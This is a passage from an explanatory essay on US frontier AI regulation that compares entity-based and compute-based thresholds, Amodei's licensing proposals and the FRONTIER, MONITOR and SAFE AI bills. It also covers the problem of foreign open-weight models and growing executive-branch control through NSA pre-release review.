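A law that binds everyone has to define whom it covers. Many proposals use a threshold of training compute, but efficient models can fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly used too little compute to fall under a bill California had just considered. They also doubt that regulators could measure training compute consistently. A developer might restart a failed run halfway through or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law would have to say whether that compute counts.

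Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the whole company, rather than individual models, once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain level. If the threshold were $1 billion, a developer spending $5 billion would be covered even if its latest model was small. The regulator could then examine company practices that aren't properties of any model, such as how the company protects its technical secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They deliberately leave open what those firms would have to do, so their proposal doesn't establish whether anyone could block a release.

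Amodei has answered that question more directly, and his answer became stricter during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models with aircraft, which need approval before they fly. He proposed that qualified third parties test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

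By November, Anthropic's CEO wanted the government to be able to stop companies from training AI systems and using them internally, as well as from releasing them publicly (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also proposed risk assessments before training, evaluators inside every frontier company with access much like an employee's, a limit on AI systems improving themselves without people, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances. Refusals would follow a defined administrative process. But the tests would now also cover "other key national security risks", which is much vaguer than his original list and would make it easier for officials to find an excuse to block a company they disliked.

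Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its chief executive's essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Part of that may be unavoidable, because the government's present power comes from broad export controls with few procedural limits, and any law that required evidence and a fair process would make some models harder to block. Hashim's stronger complaint is that the draft was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

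By December Congress had three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The table compares the bills, based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test models | What would be binding | Progress by December 2026 |
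|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government power to block dangerous models, but no federal safety standards | Revised version, with no Republican formally on it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Introduced by a Democratic senator, Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Safety standards, power to block releases, limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican supporter |

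The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill scaled developers' duties to their size and aimed at uniform national rules. The revised bill no longer stops states from going further, which may help explain why it lost Republican support. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress should act because it failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

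The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By then, at the recent pace, open-weight models could have matched today's closed models and then caught up with a later generation.

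Getting any of them into law will be difficult. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans might agree, now that they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

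### Models from outside the United States

All these remedies are much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The accord binds only its signatories. Ball's scheme offers protection from American lawsuits, which is worth little to a company that American courts cannot easily reach. Ball acknowledges that no developer can guarantee the safeguards on an open-weight model, and he calls the solution unclear. In 2025 he thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

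Regulating whole companies has a similar limit. A spending threshold could cover Moonshot's or Z.ai's business in the United States, but it could not stop either from publishing a model in China. A threshold high enough to spare start-ups might also miss a developer that had caught up without spending much. Amodei would rely on chip export rules, limits on renting data centres and action against distillation to slow such developers. Once a Chinese model is online, a regulator under any of the three bills could at most restrict American companies that host it or build on it, and the criminal group could still download it from somewhere else.

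American rules could end up strictest for the models that are easiest to recall. Leicht observes that officials accepted Fable 5's return because of its classifiers, programs that check requests and block dangerous ones. That protection depends on the developer running the model. If the government demanded equally reliable protection from open-weight models, the most capable ones would all fail. The government would then have to either restrict them or admit that it holds closed models to a higher standard.

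### Power in the executive branch

Leicht expects the US government to take more control over AI whatever Congress does, because states have always tried to control dangerous technology and frontier AI now looks dangerous to people who work in security. He describes a gradual process in which officials first ask companies to consult them, without clear legal power to require it, and the companies agree because they fear something worse. At one point the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, and it told OpenAI to wait before releasing GPT-5.6.

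An executive order on AI and cybersecurity, EO 14409, then made the arrangement more formal. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, the job of deciding which models matter to national security. Developers can voluntarily show the government a model before anyone else, and officials have about four weeks to consider it. Leicht argues that officials may never need to forbid a release, because they can delay it by taking longer to test the model. Much of the information would be secret, so intelligence agencies could keep saying that only they understood the danger.

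He also thinks such control could last, because AI, unlike encryption, depends on large data centres and expensive chips. A government could use the best models to monitor chips, watch competitors and stay ahead of them. If he is right, control over advanced AI might last because it had moved from companies to the state. The argument is much stronger for new frontier models than for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

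Leicht doesn't expect anyone to prevent the government from having this power, so he proposes dividing it. He wants civilian agencies to share the work with intelligence agencies, Congress to write the rules, and independent evaluators to do much of the testing. Evaluators who test models better than the NSA does would weaken the claim that only the government can judge them. They could also contradict an official who wanted to block or approve a model for political reasons.

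Under a law of this kind, Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 that evening in June with an emergency order, but it would then have had to give its reasons. An independent evaluator would have compared the jailbreak with what other models could do, and Anthropic could have challenged the result in court. If the evaluator found nothing new, the public would have lost access for a few days. A serious finding would have given the government a much stronger case for keeping the model off the market.

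The three bills would achieve only part of this. Each puts its regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the president chooses the commerce secretary. The MONITOR Act would have independent organisations check models, but requiring approval for every release gives officials more chances to block one. DeepLearning.AI's article raises another risk, that large companies will influence the regulator until only a few developers' models can pass.

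Leicht therefore cares less about which bill passes than about passing one soon, though he prefers the FRONTIER Act. He fears that if Congress waits for a disaster, it will give the executive even more power, as it did with the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concedes that no division of power would restrain a government determined to ignore it.
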